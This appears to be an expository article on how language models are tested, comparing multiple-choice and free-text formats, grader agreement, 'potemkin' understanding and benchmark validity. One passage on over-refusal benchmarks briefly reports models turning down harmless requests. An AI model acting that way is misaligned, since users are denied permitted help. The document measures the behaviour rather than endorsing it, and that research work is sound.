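# Free-text explanations and multiple-choice answers as tests of what language models understand

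## Multiple-choice questions, free-text answers and how each is marked

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and it can use this ability to answer questions. To measure how well a model knows a technical subject, researchers ask it a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and count the correct answers. Each item in a benchmark consists of one question and whatever a marker needs to mark the answer.

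Items come in two main formats. A multiple-choice item lists possible answers, called options. Normally one option is right, and the wrong ones are called distractors. The model has to pick out the right answer, which is called recognition. In the free-text format, the model sees no options and has to write the answer itself, which is called production. A free-text answer can be short, such as a number or a name, or it can be an explanation, which must give both a result and the reasons for it. A model may do better in one format than in the other. The format gap is its multiple-choice accuracy minus its free-text accuracy on the same questions.

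### One question in three forms

An exercise in elementary probability can serve as an example of each format:

> A disease affects 1% of people. A test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. How likely is a person who tests positive to have the disease?

Take 1,000 people. Ten of them are ill, and the test detects 9. The other 990 are healthy, and the test flags 9% of them, which comes to 89.1 on average. So 98.1 people test positive, of whom 9 are ill, and the answer is 9/98.1, or about 9.2%. Bayes' theorem, the general rule for such problems, gives the same result from the probabilities directly:

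(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092

The multiple-choice version of the question has four options: (A) 9%, (B) 81%, (C) 90%, (D) 91%. Each wrong option matches a mistake someone might make. The 90% figure is the chance that an ill person tests positive, which is easy to confuse with the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. The test is correctly negative for 91% of healthy people. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives 81%, which has no useful meaning here. The correct answer, 9%, is also the false-alarm rate in the question, so a model could get the mark by just copying that figure.

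For the short-answer form, the examiner removes only the options. The model has to arrive at "about 9.2%" without them, but a marker who saw just "9%" would still be unsure where the number came from.

The third form asks for an explanation of why the figure is so low when the test detects 90% of cases. A good answer points out that healthy people outnumber ill people by 99 to 1, so the small share of healthy people who test positive (about 89 people) far outnumbers the large share of ill people who do (9 people). A complete explanation needs both the rarity of the disease and the rate of false alarms, because if the test wrongly flagged only 0.1% of healthy people, a positive result would mean a 90% chance of illness even though the disease would be just as rare.

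### Why multiple choice became the standard

Frederick J. Kelly introduced the multiple-choice question in 1916 as a quick and objective alternative to marking essays, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) recount in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Kelly later warned that such tests reduce learning to searching for shortcuts. The format still spread because it was efficient, first in schools and then in research on language models.

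Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, chose multiple choice because text that a model writes freely is "notoriously difficult to evaluate", whereas a program can mark multiple-choice answers by comparing letters. Their benchmark, MMLU, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, which students collected from practice exams and other free sources online. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, see the same advantage in multiple choice, which they call cheap and exact, with no need for a judge.

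The chance level, the score expected from random guessing, is 1/k for questions with k options, so it is 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored no better than chance, while the full version, with 175 billion, scored 43.9%. That score somewhat overstates what the model knew. A model that knew 25% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same, since a quarter of its guesses would be right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at roughly 89.8%, partly by educated guess, and crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%.

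By 2024 MMLU no longer separated the leading models, most of which scored between 86% and 87%. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) attributed this to errors in the questions, a shortage of questions that need reasoning, and the small number of wrong options, which might let models find shortcuts to the answer. They discarded 5,886 questions that most of eight small models could answer, added harder problems from other collections, and had GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong options to raise the number of choices from four to ten. Experts then removed any of these options that were actually correct. The resulting benchmark has 12,032 questions with an average of 9.47 options, so random guessing would score a little above 10%. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, scored 72.6%, compared with 87.4% on MMLU.

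*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) as a set of 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not help much. Experts in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled people from outside it scored 34% after spending more than half an hour per question with full web access. Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts did not. GPT-4 scored 39% on this subset when the benchmark appeared.

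In late 2026 the best models score so high on these tests that little room for improvement remains. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, with 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers on 198 questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led a second firm's ranking, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, with 95.45% on September 1, 2026. The top ten models there are within 2.3 percentage points, a difference of four or five questions, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. On MMLU-Pro, the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* is 89.8%, by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model from 2025. Eltahir and colleagues measured the same score for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash on a selection of MMLU-Pro items, which the model answered without first reasoning in writing. The pattern is general, and Stanford HAI's *AI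 Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests that their makers expected to stay hard for years but that models saturated in months.

### Reading a multiple-choice reply

Marking a multiple-choice item takes no judgement once the choice is clear, but a program first has to establish which option the model chose. One method uses only the option letters. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before producing each token they assign a probability to every candidate. Hendrycks and colleagues ended each question with "Answer:", compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, and counted the most probable letter as the model's choice. On the medical item, a model for which C was the most probable letter would be recorded as answering 90%, even if C was only slightly more probable than A.

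Most current tests are instead marked from the model's written reply. The model writes out its reasoning and then states its choice in a prescribed wording, which a program searches for. The reasoning can change the score a good deal, and on MMLU-Pro it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 19%. The rule for replies in which the program finds no answer can also make a large difference. Wang and colleagues try a second search pattern and, if that fails too, enter a random option. The research organisation Epoch AI gives such replies no points. Under this rule, three older models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, well below the chance level of 25%. Those scores reflect trouble with formatting and are little evidence of what the models know about science.

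In a third method, the cloze method, the model receives the question without the list of options. A program then calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. For the medical item, the program would compare the probabilities of "9%", "81%", "90%" and "91%". This prevents the model from comparing the options with one another, but it also prevents the model from working through the question before answering, which is part of what makes recent models strong.

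The choice of method can change which answer is recorded. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), a different team from the makers of MMLU-Pro, compared the most probable first token with the answer the model then wrote. In the worst cases the two differed on more than 60% of questions. A model may open with "Sure" or decline to answer, and the first token is then a poor guide to the rest of the reply. Forcing replies to begin with an option letter did not remove the mismatch. The experiments in *Look at the Text* (2024) support marking the written reply, which is also what a user would read, because where the two methods disagreed, the written answers changed less when the researchers reworded the question.

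### Marking free text

Free text is harder to mark because a correct answer can take many forms. "9.2%", "roughly 0.09" and "about one in eleven" are all acceptable answers to the medical question, but a program that checked for an exact match with "9.2%" would reject the last two. Programs with fixed rules can recognise many equivalent mathematical expressions, but marking ordinary prose requires a grader that understands it.

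Human graders usually mark against a reference answer, which is known to be right, because few of them could judge graduate questions in every field unaided. Chandak and colleagues had people mark 800 model replies to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond this way. The graders could use web search and calculators, and each reply took them more than a minute on average. At one minute each, marking one model's answers to all of MMLU-Pro would take one person 200 hours.

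A model grader, a language model that marks another model's answers, is much faster. In answer matching, the first model receives the question without options and writes its reply. The grader then receives the question, the reply and the reference answer, and checks whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. A model grader can also work without a reference answer, but then it has to judge whether the reply is correct. If it makes the common mistake about medical tests, it will accept a reply of 90%. Given the reference answer of 9.2%, it only has to notice that the two figures differ. Chandak and colleagues found that recent models, when given the reference answer, agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. The method suits questions with a single right answer, and the questions must be specific enough to make sense without the options.

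An explanation rarely has only one correct wording or line of argument, so marking it requires a rubric, a list of criteria for earning points that is fixed before marking begins. A rubric for the medical item might award one point for saying that ill people are a small minority, another for applying the 9% false-alarm rate to the healthy majority, and a third for comparing the resulting 89 false positives with the 9 true ones. A person or a model can apply the rubric. The examiner may add up the points or give credit only to answers that meet every criterion.

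These methods have now replaced multiple choice in at least one prominent ranking. None of the nine tests in the current index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* is multiple choice, and the firm lists GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro among its legacy evaluations. The index instead uses programming tasks, office tasks and questions that require an open answer. For one large set of academic questions, an "equality checker" model compares each reply with the reference answer. For questions about long documents, a model grader applies a rubric and gives credit only if the answer meets every criterion.

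### Measuring agreement between graders

When grading requires judgement, the score may depend on the grader. A score's reliability is how little it changes with the grader, the run or the sample of questions. This is separate from its validity, which is how well it supports the conclusion someone draws from it. For example, two graders who both accept 90% as the answer to the medical question agree with each other, but 90% is the wrong answer.

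The obvious measure of agreement is the share of answers on which two graders give the same mark, but it can mislead. Suppose that two graders each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail. Each passes 80, and they agree on 90. Had they handed out their marks at random, at those same rates, both would have passed an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would have failed it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They would have agreed on 68% of the answers without reading any of them. Chance-corrected agreement asks how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the graders cover:

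(0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32 ≈ 0.69

This is Scott's pi. It equals 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. The correction matters most when nearly every answer passes. If each grader had passed 95 of the 100 answers and they had again agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.905 and pi would be slightly below zero. The two graders would not have failed any of the same answers.

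Cohen's kappa uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. Scott's pi applies the average of the two pass rates to both graders, whereas kappa uses each grader's own rate. The two measures are equal when the graders are equally lenient, as in the example above. If one grader passes 90 answers out of 100 and the other passes 70, and they agree on 80, chance agreement is 0.68 for pi and 0.66 for kappa, which gives a pi of 0.38 and a kappa of 0.41. Pi is therefore slightly lower than kappa when the graders differ in leniency.

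Chandak and colleagues used the same statistic to compare two ways of testing a small model on competition mathematics problems. In one, a program checked the model's free-text answers by rule. The other scored the model by the probability it gave to each option's text. Pi between the two sets of marks was 0.07, so whether the model passed an item by one method gave almost no indication of whether it passed by the other.

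## What it means to understand a subject and what a test score can show

Chandak and colleagues found almost no agreement between two ways of testing the same small model. Which result to believe depends on what the test is for. A developer who wants to predict how a model will do on more questions of the same kind only needs a representative sample of them. Someone who wants to know whether the model understands probability also needs an idea of what understanding is and a reason to think the test can detect it.

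### What people who understand a concept can do

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) brings together several philosophical accounts of understanding. Some philosophers define it as grasping how known facts are connected. Others emphasise the abilities it brings, such as handling new and hypothetical cases, making reliable predictions and giving explanations that rest on principles. Queloz and Beckmann add that people look for understanding because it is a good sign of competence. A patient wants a doctor who will succeed in unfamiliar cases as well as routine ones, but cannot watch the doctor treat hundreds of people first. It is much quicker to find out whether the doctor understands the disease, for example by asking for an explanation. On this view, understanding is a fact about how someone's mind is organised, and is distinct from the competence it indicates.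 The philosopher Robert Brandom rejects this distinction and holds that understanding simply is practical mastery.

When testing understanding, it helps to separate four abilities. The medical question from the previous section is about the probability that a person who tests positive is ill, which doctors call the positive predictive value. Someone who understands this concept can define it in words. They can classify cases, recognizing that "9 of the 98 people who tested positive were ill" is an example of it and "9 of the 10 ill people tested positive" is not. They can apply it by calculating the figure for another disease and test. And they can explain why the figure is so low for a test that detects 90% of cases. Classifying is a form of recognition, whereas the other three normally require production.

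In people, these abilities tend to occur together. Someone who cites a principle to explain the low figure normally uses the same principle to calculate it, so a good explanation is evidence that they will also calculate correctly. Examiners rely on this when they test one or two of the abilities and assume the rest.

### From passing an exam to understanding the subject

Many benchmarks consist of exam questions written for people, and MMLU is one of them. When a model does well on such an exam, the conclusion that it understands the subject rests on three premises:

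1. The model passed the exam.
2. No person who misunderstands the subject would pass the exam.
3. If the model misunderstands the subject, it does so in a way that people do too.

Marking the answers settles the first premise, although guessing and badly formatted replies can distort the score. The second comes from long experience with human candidates. Examiners know the usual mistakes and write questions that expose them, which is how the medical item got its wrong options of 81%, 90% and 91%. This experience applies to a model only if the third premise is also true. Examiners have never had to check the third premise for people because it is true of them by definition.

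A weaker conclusion needs only the first premise. If a model correctly answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions, it will probably answer about 95% of other questions from the same source correctly. But few people use a model only to answer exam questions.

### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize this argument in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Let X be the set of all strings (pieces of text) relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of it. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1} that assigns 1 to strings that are valid under that interpretation and 0 to all others. Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might have, so every member other than f\* is a human misunderstanding.

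A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings in X with the following property:

If f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who judges every string in the keystone set correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation. Such sets can be small because people misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. Someone who believes a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5 will get every example wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

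Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models might have. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f\* on the whole keystone set but differs from f\* somewhere else. Each string on which it differs is a potemkin, named after the fake village fronts that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are a valid test for models if F_l = F_h. It is enough for F_l to be a subset of F_h, since the test remains valid if models make only some of the human mistakes.

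The medical question shows why a keystone for people can fail for a model. Suppose people make only two mistakes: they answer with the detection rate, or they subtract the false-alarm rate from it. A model might instead answer with the false-alarm rate. The table gives the answer each method produces, first with the original figures and then for a test that wrongly flags only 0.1% of healthy people.

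| Method | False alarms 9% | False alarms 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 9.2% | 90.1% |
| Taking the detection rate | 90% | 90% |
| Subtracting false alarms from detections | 81% | 89.9% |
| Copying the false-alarm rate | 9% | 0.1% |

When answers are rounded to whole percentages, the original question is a keystone on its own for these people, because both human mistakes give a wrong answer. However, the model that copies would pass it. The altered question would expose the copying, but both human mistakes lead to the right answer after rounding, so an examiner who knew only human candidates would have no reason to include it.

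### The potemkin experiment

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models have such gaps, using definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, 9 concepts from game theory such as the Nash equilibrium, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Of the 224 definitions, 94.2% were correct.

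The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. In the classification task, they decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and for the biases, psychologists labelled posts from a Reddit forum. In the generation task, the models produced an instance that met extra conditions, such as a game in which only one player has a strictly dominant strategy. In the editing task, they changed an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance, for example by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

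The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong for concepts it had defined correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled this share so that guessing between yes and no, which is wrong half the time, would give a rate of 1. The overall rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. So the models gave wrong answers to about 27% of the classification questions and 40% of the other two kinds.

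The results differ a good deal by domain. Each domain's figures in the table below are simple averages of the seven models' rates.

| Domain | Classification (doubled) | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Game theory | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Psychological biases | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Overall rate | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The models were worst at classifying psychological biases but best at generating examples of them, and the reverse was true for game theory. The tasks probably explain part of this. Whether the writer of a Reddit post shows a particular bias is partly a matter of opinion, and the labels were the majority view of three psychologists. The game theory prompts often added conditions that have little to do with the concept, such as requiring all the numbers in the payoff table to be different, and a model could fail on those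 alone. Each model also produced only one example per concept, so the generation rates for single domains are rough. For example, Gemini-2.0's rate of 1.00 in game theory is based on at most nine answers.

The failure in one of the examples is hard to attribute to the task. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it was asked to complete such a poem, it ended a line with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". It then correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme.

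To look for such contradictions systematically, the researchers ran a separate test in which nine models wrote true and false examples of each concept. They then asked each model, in a new query, whether its own example was an instance of the concept. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, or 0.22 on the doubled scale. Scores on that scale ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, to 0.64 for GPT-4o. This result is also a problem for the formal framework, which assigns each model a single interpretation f. A model that offers a string as a valid example and later rejects it has no single f, and some of its errors may be slips rather than signs of a stable misunderstanding.

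Free-text answers can overstate understanding as well, so neither format is a gold standard. A model has to write a free-text answer without seeing options, but it can do so without understanding the subject. A definition is a free-text answer, and the models in the experiment wrote correct definitions of concepts that they often could not use. Definitions of well-known concepts appear in many textbooks and websites, and a model can learn to reproduce them without learning to do anything else with the concept. A model that recites Bayes' theorem perfectly may still answer 90% to the medical question.

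### How well the argument holds up

The weakest part of the experiment is its keystone. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot use, and that Mancoridis and colleagues neither prove that a definition is a sufficient keystone nor test any people. This is a serious gap. If people who can define a concept also failed a quarter of the classification questions, the results would show that definitions are poor tests for everyone, and nothing peculiar to models. The post's author still thinks that the human rate would probably be lower than the models'. (The post also halves all of the published rates to undo the doubling. That is right for classification, but the generation and editing rates were never doubled, so its figure of 20% for them should be 40%.)

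Mancoridis and colleagues tried to answer the objection by making the keystone stricter. In a simulation, they counted a concept as passed only if the model defined it correctly and classified several examples correctly. Performance on ten further examples improved only modestly. This result makes it less likely that a slightly longer exam would have solved the problem, but it does not replace a comparison with people.

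The researchers also marked the definitions themselves, and lenient marking would have inflated the potemkin rate by including concepts that the model had defined wrongly. But the effect is limited. If one in ten of the accepted definitions was wrong, and the model failed the generation task in all of those cases, excluding them would lower the potemkin rate on that task from 40% to about 33%.

The age of the models is a harder limitation to address, because all seven date from 2024 or early 2025 and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the experiment on 2026 models. The closest available test of newer models is by Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a faulty version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing key words. Six model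 configurations, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, then judged whether each definition was correct. Opus 4.6 accepted 74.6% of the correct definitions and rejected 63.0% of the faulty ones. The other five rejected about 90% or more of the faulty definitions but also most of the correct ones. Averaged over both kinds, accuracy was between 56% and 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

These figures are weaker evidence than the potemkin rates, though they look as bad. Ejaz and colleagues did not check whether the models could define the terms themselves. Some of the faulty definitions are still reasonable, since deleting a phrase does not always make a definition wrong. The published prompt also has a place for the definition but no separate one for the term, and a model would have good reason to object if the prompt left the term unclear. The researchers examined a sample of correct definitions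 that GPT-5.2 with reasoning had wrongly rejected, and judged 62% of its criticisms coherent and accurate but too strict. Opus 4.6 sometimes made the opposite error. It accepted a definition of demand paging, a way of managing computer memory, that no longer mentioned where the data goes. Its own explanation supplied the missing destination, so the model evidently had the knowledge but did not use it to find the fault.

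Other results from 2026 suggest that the gap depends on how difficult the material is. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) divides its items into recall, conceptual and applied questions. In one area of high-school physical science, all three types had a mean item difficulty of 0.93, which in test analysis normally means the share of correct answers. However, material this easy leaves little room for a gap to appear.

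On harder material, success in one case is poor evidence of success in the next. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested models on visual puzzles that required them to work out a rule from three examples and apply it to ten new grids. The best model overall, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If Qwen's correct answers had been spread randomly over the puzzles, it would have solved all ten grids in only about 1% of them. The models could therefore work out some of the rules, but testing one grid per puzzle would not have shown which ones. The study included only models with public weights, and stronger closed models might do better.

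Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, accept the observations of Mancoridis and colleagues but dispute the word "potemkin". They cite studies of language models' internal workings that show many mechanisms, some reliable and some not, working in parallel on the same task. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, one part of the network estimates that the sum is near 92 while another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the carrying method taught in school. Its abilities to add and to explain addition are both real, but they depend on different mechanisms. Similarly, GPT-4o may have understood rhyme well without that understanding controlling what it wrote.

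If this is right, a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge, any more than a correct definition proves that it can use it. The mechanism might be present but inactive, or less reliable mechanisms might have outweighed it. In one study that Queloz and Beckmann describe, researchers strengthened the reliable mechanisms in models that were failing to balance parentheses, and accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 100%. Whether the knowledge is missing or unused matters little to someone who has to rely on the output, since a poem that was supposed to rhyme but doesn't is useless either way. For an examiner, both accounts imply that a model's ability to define, classify, apply and explain a concept has to be tested separately.

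### Two ways for a test to lack validity

The same test can be valid for one conclusion and not for another. The 94.2% is a good measure of how often the seven models could define the 32 concepts, but it is misleading about how well they understood them.

A test can fail because it covers too little of the ability it is meant to measure, a problem that specialists in educational testing call construct underrepresentation. Examples include an exam that consists only of definitions and a probability exam in which every medical question uses the same figures. The scores may be accurate and perfectly reliable, but they leave out much of what the examiner wants to know.

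The other classic failure, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when scores depend on something besides the ability being tested. It can raise a score, as when a model gets the medical item right by copying the 9% from the question. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that seemed to have learned to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones but was relying on the actors' names. Replacing a name often reversed its classification. The same failure can lower a score. If a model understands the Nash equilibrium but repeats a number in the payoff table, its answer to the generation task is marked as a failure to use the concept.

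A single test can have both problems. A multiple-choice exam on definitions would not test the use of concepts, and the wording of its options might give away answers.

### Whether benchmarks measure what their labels say

Researchers can look for these failures without inspecting every question by comparing how different benchmarks rank the same models. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank the models similarly, which psychologists call convergent validity. Their rankings should be less similar to those from a benchmark that measures something else, which psychologists call discriminant validity.

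Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 56 benchmarks, which they ran on 53 models. They labeled each benchmark by what its makers say it measures. Seventeen were labeled as tests of capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, and 39 as tests of aspects of safety such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. After removing four benchmarks on which the models scored too similarly and four with formatting problems, they compared the model rankings from every pair of the remaining 48. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

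Benchmarks with the same capability label ranked the models similarly, but often no more similarly than benchmarks with different labels did. A model's place on the knowledge benchmarks predicted its place on the reasoning benchmarks about as well as one reasoning benchmark predicted another. Only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities. The researchers also tried to predict which questions each model would get right. For pairs of one knowledge and one reasoning benchmark, giving each model two separate ability scores instead of one hardly improved the predictions. A high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is therefore little reason to credit a model with an ability distinct from what the "knowledge" benchmarks measure.

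For several safety labels, such as bias and refusal, benchmarks with the same label often produced unrelated or even opposite rankings of models. BBQ, a bias benchmark, includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The correct option is that the question cannot be answered. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced about men or because it reasons badly. The models' accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to their results on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks, as one would expect if poor reasoning were causing some of their errors.

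The comparison also worked as intended in some cases. Over-refusal benchmarks, which count how often a model turns down harmless requests, were designed to detect the excessive caution that refusal benchmarks miss, and they ranked the models in almost the reverse order.

Desai and colleagues then examined whether the way answers are scored affects the rankings. They sorted the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal into multiple choice, free text marked by exact match, and free text marked by a model grader. In a regression on the correlations between benchmarks, sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, against 0.138 for sharing a label. When they sorted the benchmarks only by whether a model graded the answers, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and sharing a label no longer made any positive difference. A multiple-choice benchmark for refusal grouped with other multiple-choice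 benchmarks rather than with the free-text benchmarks for refusal.

The results held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, but these correlations do not show why the rankings agree or differ. Models that are more capable overall tend to do better on most tests, and the researchers did not remove this common factor, which might hide a real difference between knowledge and reasoning. Low correlations between safety benchmarks may mean that "bias" covers several distinct problems, each of which some benchmark measures well. The benchmarks differ in their questions as well as their formats, so some of the apparent effect of format may come from the questions. Isolating the effect of format requires putting the same questions to the same models in more than one format.

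## Recognising, checking and producing an answer

Take a question Q and let A(Q) be the set of all its correct answers. For the medical question, A(Q) contains every acceptable way of stating 9.2%. An examiner can set three tasks with the same question:

- Choosing: given Q and a list of k options, exactly one of which belongs to A(Q), pick that option.
- Checking: given Q and a single answer, say whether it belongs to A(Q).
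- Producing: given Q alone, write any member of A(Q).

A multiple-choice question requires recognising the right answer among k options, while a free-text question requires producing one. True-or-false questions require checking a given answer, as does grading an answer without a reference answer. Blind guessing succeeds with probability 1/k at recognising, one half at checking and almost never at producing.

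### Which task is harder

Someone who can check answers reliably can also choose the right one from a list, by checking each option in turn. The reverse does not hold, because choosing takes only enough knowledge to tell the right option from the others. In the medical question, a person who realises that false positives far outnumber true positives knows that the probability is well below half, and can choose 9% because it is the only option that low. The same person could not tell whether 20%, shown alone, was correct.

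Producing an answer can be much harder than checking one. Checking that 83 is a factor of 8,051 takes one division, but finding a factor by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23, because 83 is the 23rd prime and none of the earlier ones works. For a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes, a computer can check a factor almost instantly, but trying the primes in order would take longer than the age of the universe. Much better methods exist, but factoring such numbers is still far harder than checking a factor, and RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on this difference. A multiple-choice question about the factors of a large number therefore tests division, since it can be answered by dividing the number by each option.

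In principle, a perfect checker could produce an answer by trying every possible answer until one passed. How much harder it is to produce an answer than to check one depends on how long that search is and whether checking has a shortcut. For the medical question, the search is short and there is little shortcut, since a person can only confirm that exactly 9.2% is right by doing the calculation that produces it.

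Producing an answer can also be easier than checking one. Anyone can write down a 200-digit number that is not prime, for instance one that ends in zero, but checking whether a given odd number of that length is prime takes substantial computation. Production is easy here because A(Q) has many members that are easy to find. When a question has several correct answers, being able to produce one also doesn't guarantee recognising another. For example, a student who can name one treatment for a disease may overlook a different one in a list.

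Most benchmark questions have only one correct answer, apart from differences in wording. Someone who can produce that answer can also choose it, by answering first and then looking for the matching option. A model that always did this would never do worse on the multiple-choice version. But a model that sees the options does not have to answer first, and it may choose a distractor even when it could have produced the correct answer.

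### Right in one format and wrong in the other

*LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on recordings that last from ten minutes to more than two hours, and poses 1,080 questions both with four options and as free text. When one item asked for a summary, five leading models (three versions of Google's Gemini and two of Alibaba's Qwen) all gave the right answer in free text, but none chose it from the list. Four of them picked a more dramatic wrong option.

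Another item, on when the first customer testimonial began, had the opposite result. All five models chose the correct time, 8:12, from four options. Without the options, their answers ranged from 1:14 to 8:44, and none was within five seconds of the correct time, as the rubric required. Two of the models quoted the sentence that opens the testimonial, so they had found the right moment but gave the wrong time for it.

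To see how common each pattern was, the researchers counted a free-text answer as right if it earned at least 80% of the rubric's points and wrong if it earned at most 20%. They set aside the answers in between, about 39% of the total. The table shows the remaining answers as shares of all pairs of a model and a question.

| | Free text right | Free text wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice right | 21% | 19% |
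| Multiple choice wrong | 6% | 15% |

Success in multiple choice alone (19%) was three times as common as success in free text alone. Luck explains some of this difference. A model that guesses blindly among four options is right once for every three times it is wrong, so if the 15% of cases in the bottom right cell, where both answers were wrong, were failed guesses, we would expect lucky guesses in about another 5%. The true share of lucky guesses is probably higher, because GPT-5.4 chose the right option 41% of the time without access to the recordings. At that rate, lucky guesses would account for about 10% of cases, which still leaves almost half of the 19% unexplained.

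The gap also depended on the skill being tested. On questions about when something happened, the models' free-text score was 53% of their multiple-choice score. On counting questions, they did about equally badly in both formats. A model can use a list of times to confirm one it could not have stated itself, but seeing possible totals is little help if it has not managed to count.

### What exams for people show

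In *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner (2023) combined 102 studies of school exams, university exams and ability tests. On average, people scored 0.65 standard deviations higher when they could choose from options than when they had to write an answer. If scores follow a bell curve, the average written score would fall near the 26th percentile of multiple-choice scores. The difference was 0.52 standard deviations when both formats used the same questions and 0.88 when they used different ones, so studies that change the questions along with the format can exaggerate its effect.

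The average correlation between the two scores was 0.67, so one score accounts for about 45% of the variation in the other (0.67² ≈ 0.45). *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place in written summative assessment in clinical medicine?* reports that an earlier meta-analysis by Rodriguez found much higher correlations, 0.92 for tests that shared their questions and 0.85 for tests that did not.

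Most of this disagreement probably comes from measurement error. Every exam score is partly luck, which lowers the correlation between any two exams:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If both tests have a reliability of 0.75, a true correlation of 0.90 will appear as 0.90 × 0.75 ≈ 0.68. Rodriguez's higher figures seem to be corrected for this unreliability, since Breuer and colleagues give his uncorrected average as 0.67, the same as their own. Breuer and colleagues also excluded correlations above 0.90 as outliers, which lowers their average somewhat. With or without the correction, people who do well in one format usually do well in the other, and using the same questions in both formats strengthens the correlation only a little.

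Two tests can correlate highly, because they rank people similarly, even when one is much harder. If everyone scored exactly 30 points lower on the written test, the correlation would be perfect. *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice* (Goecke, Staab and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that comes close to this case. The researchers took 72 factual questions from an existing collection, such as what the capital of Sweden is, and presented them in three versions: with four options, with a cue such as the first letter of the answer, and with no help. Among 142 people, the multiple-choice version was much easier than the version without help, by 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations, and the cued version fell in between.

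In a second study, 300 people answered 24 questions in each of three formats. A statistical model that gave each person a separate ability for each format fitted the results no better than a model with one ability for all three. Separate abilities for natural sciences, social sciences, humanities and life sciences did improve the fit. People's rankings therefore depended more on which subjects they knew than on the answer format. The questions had one-word answers, so the result is weak evidence about essays or explanations.

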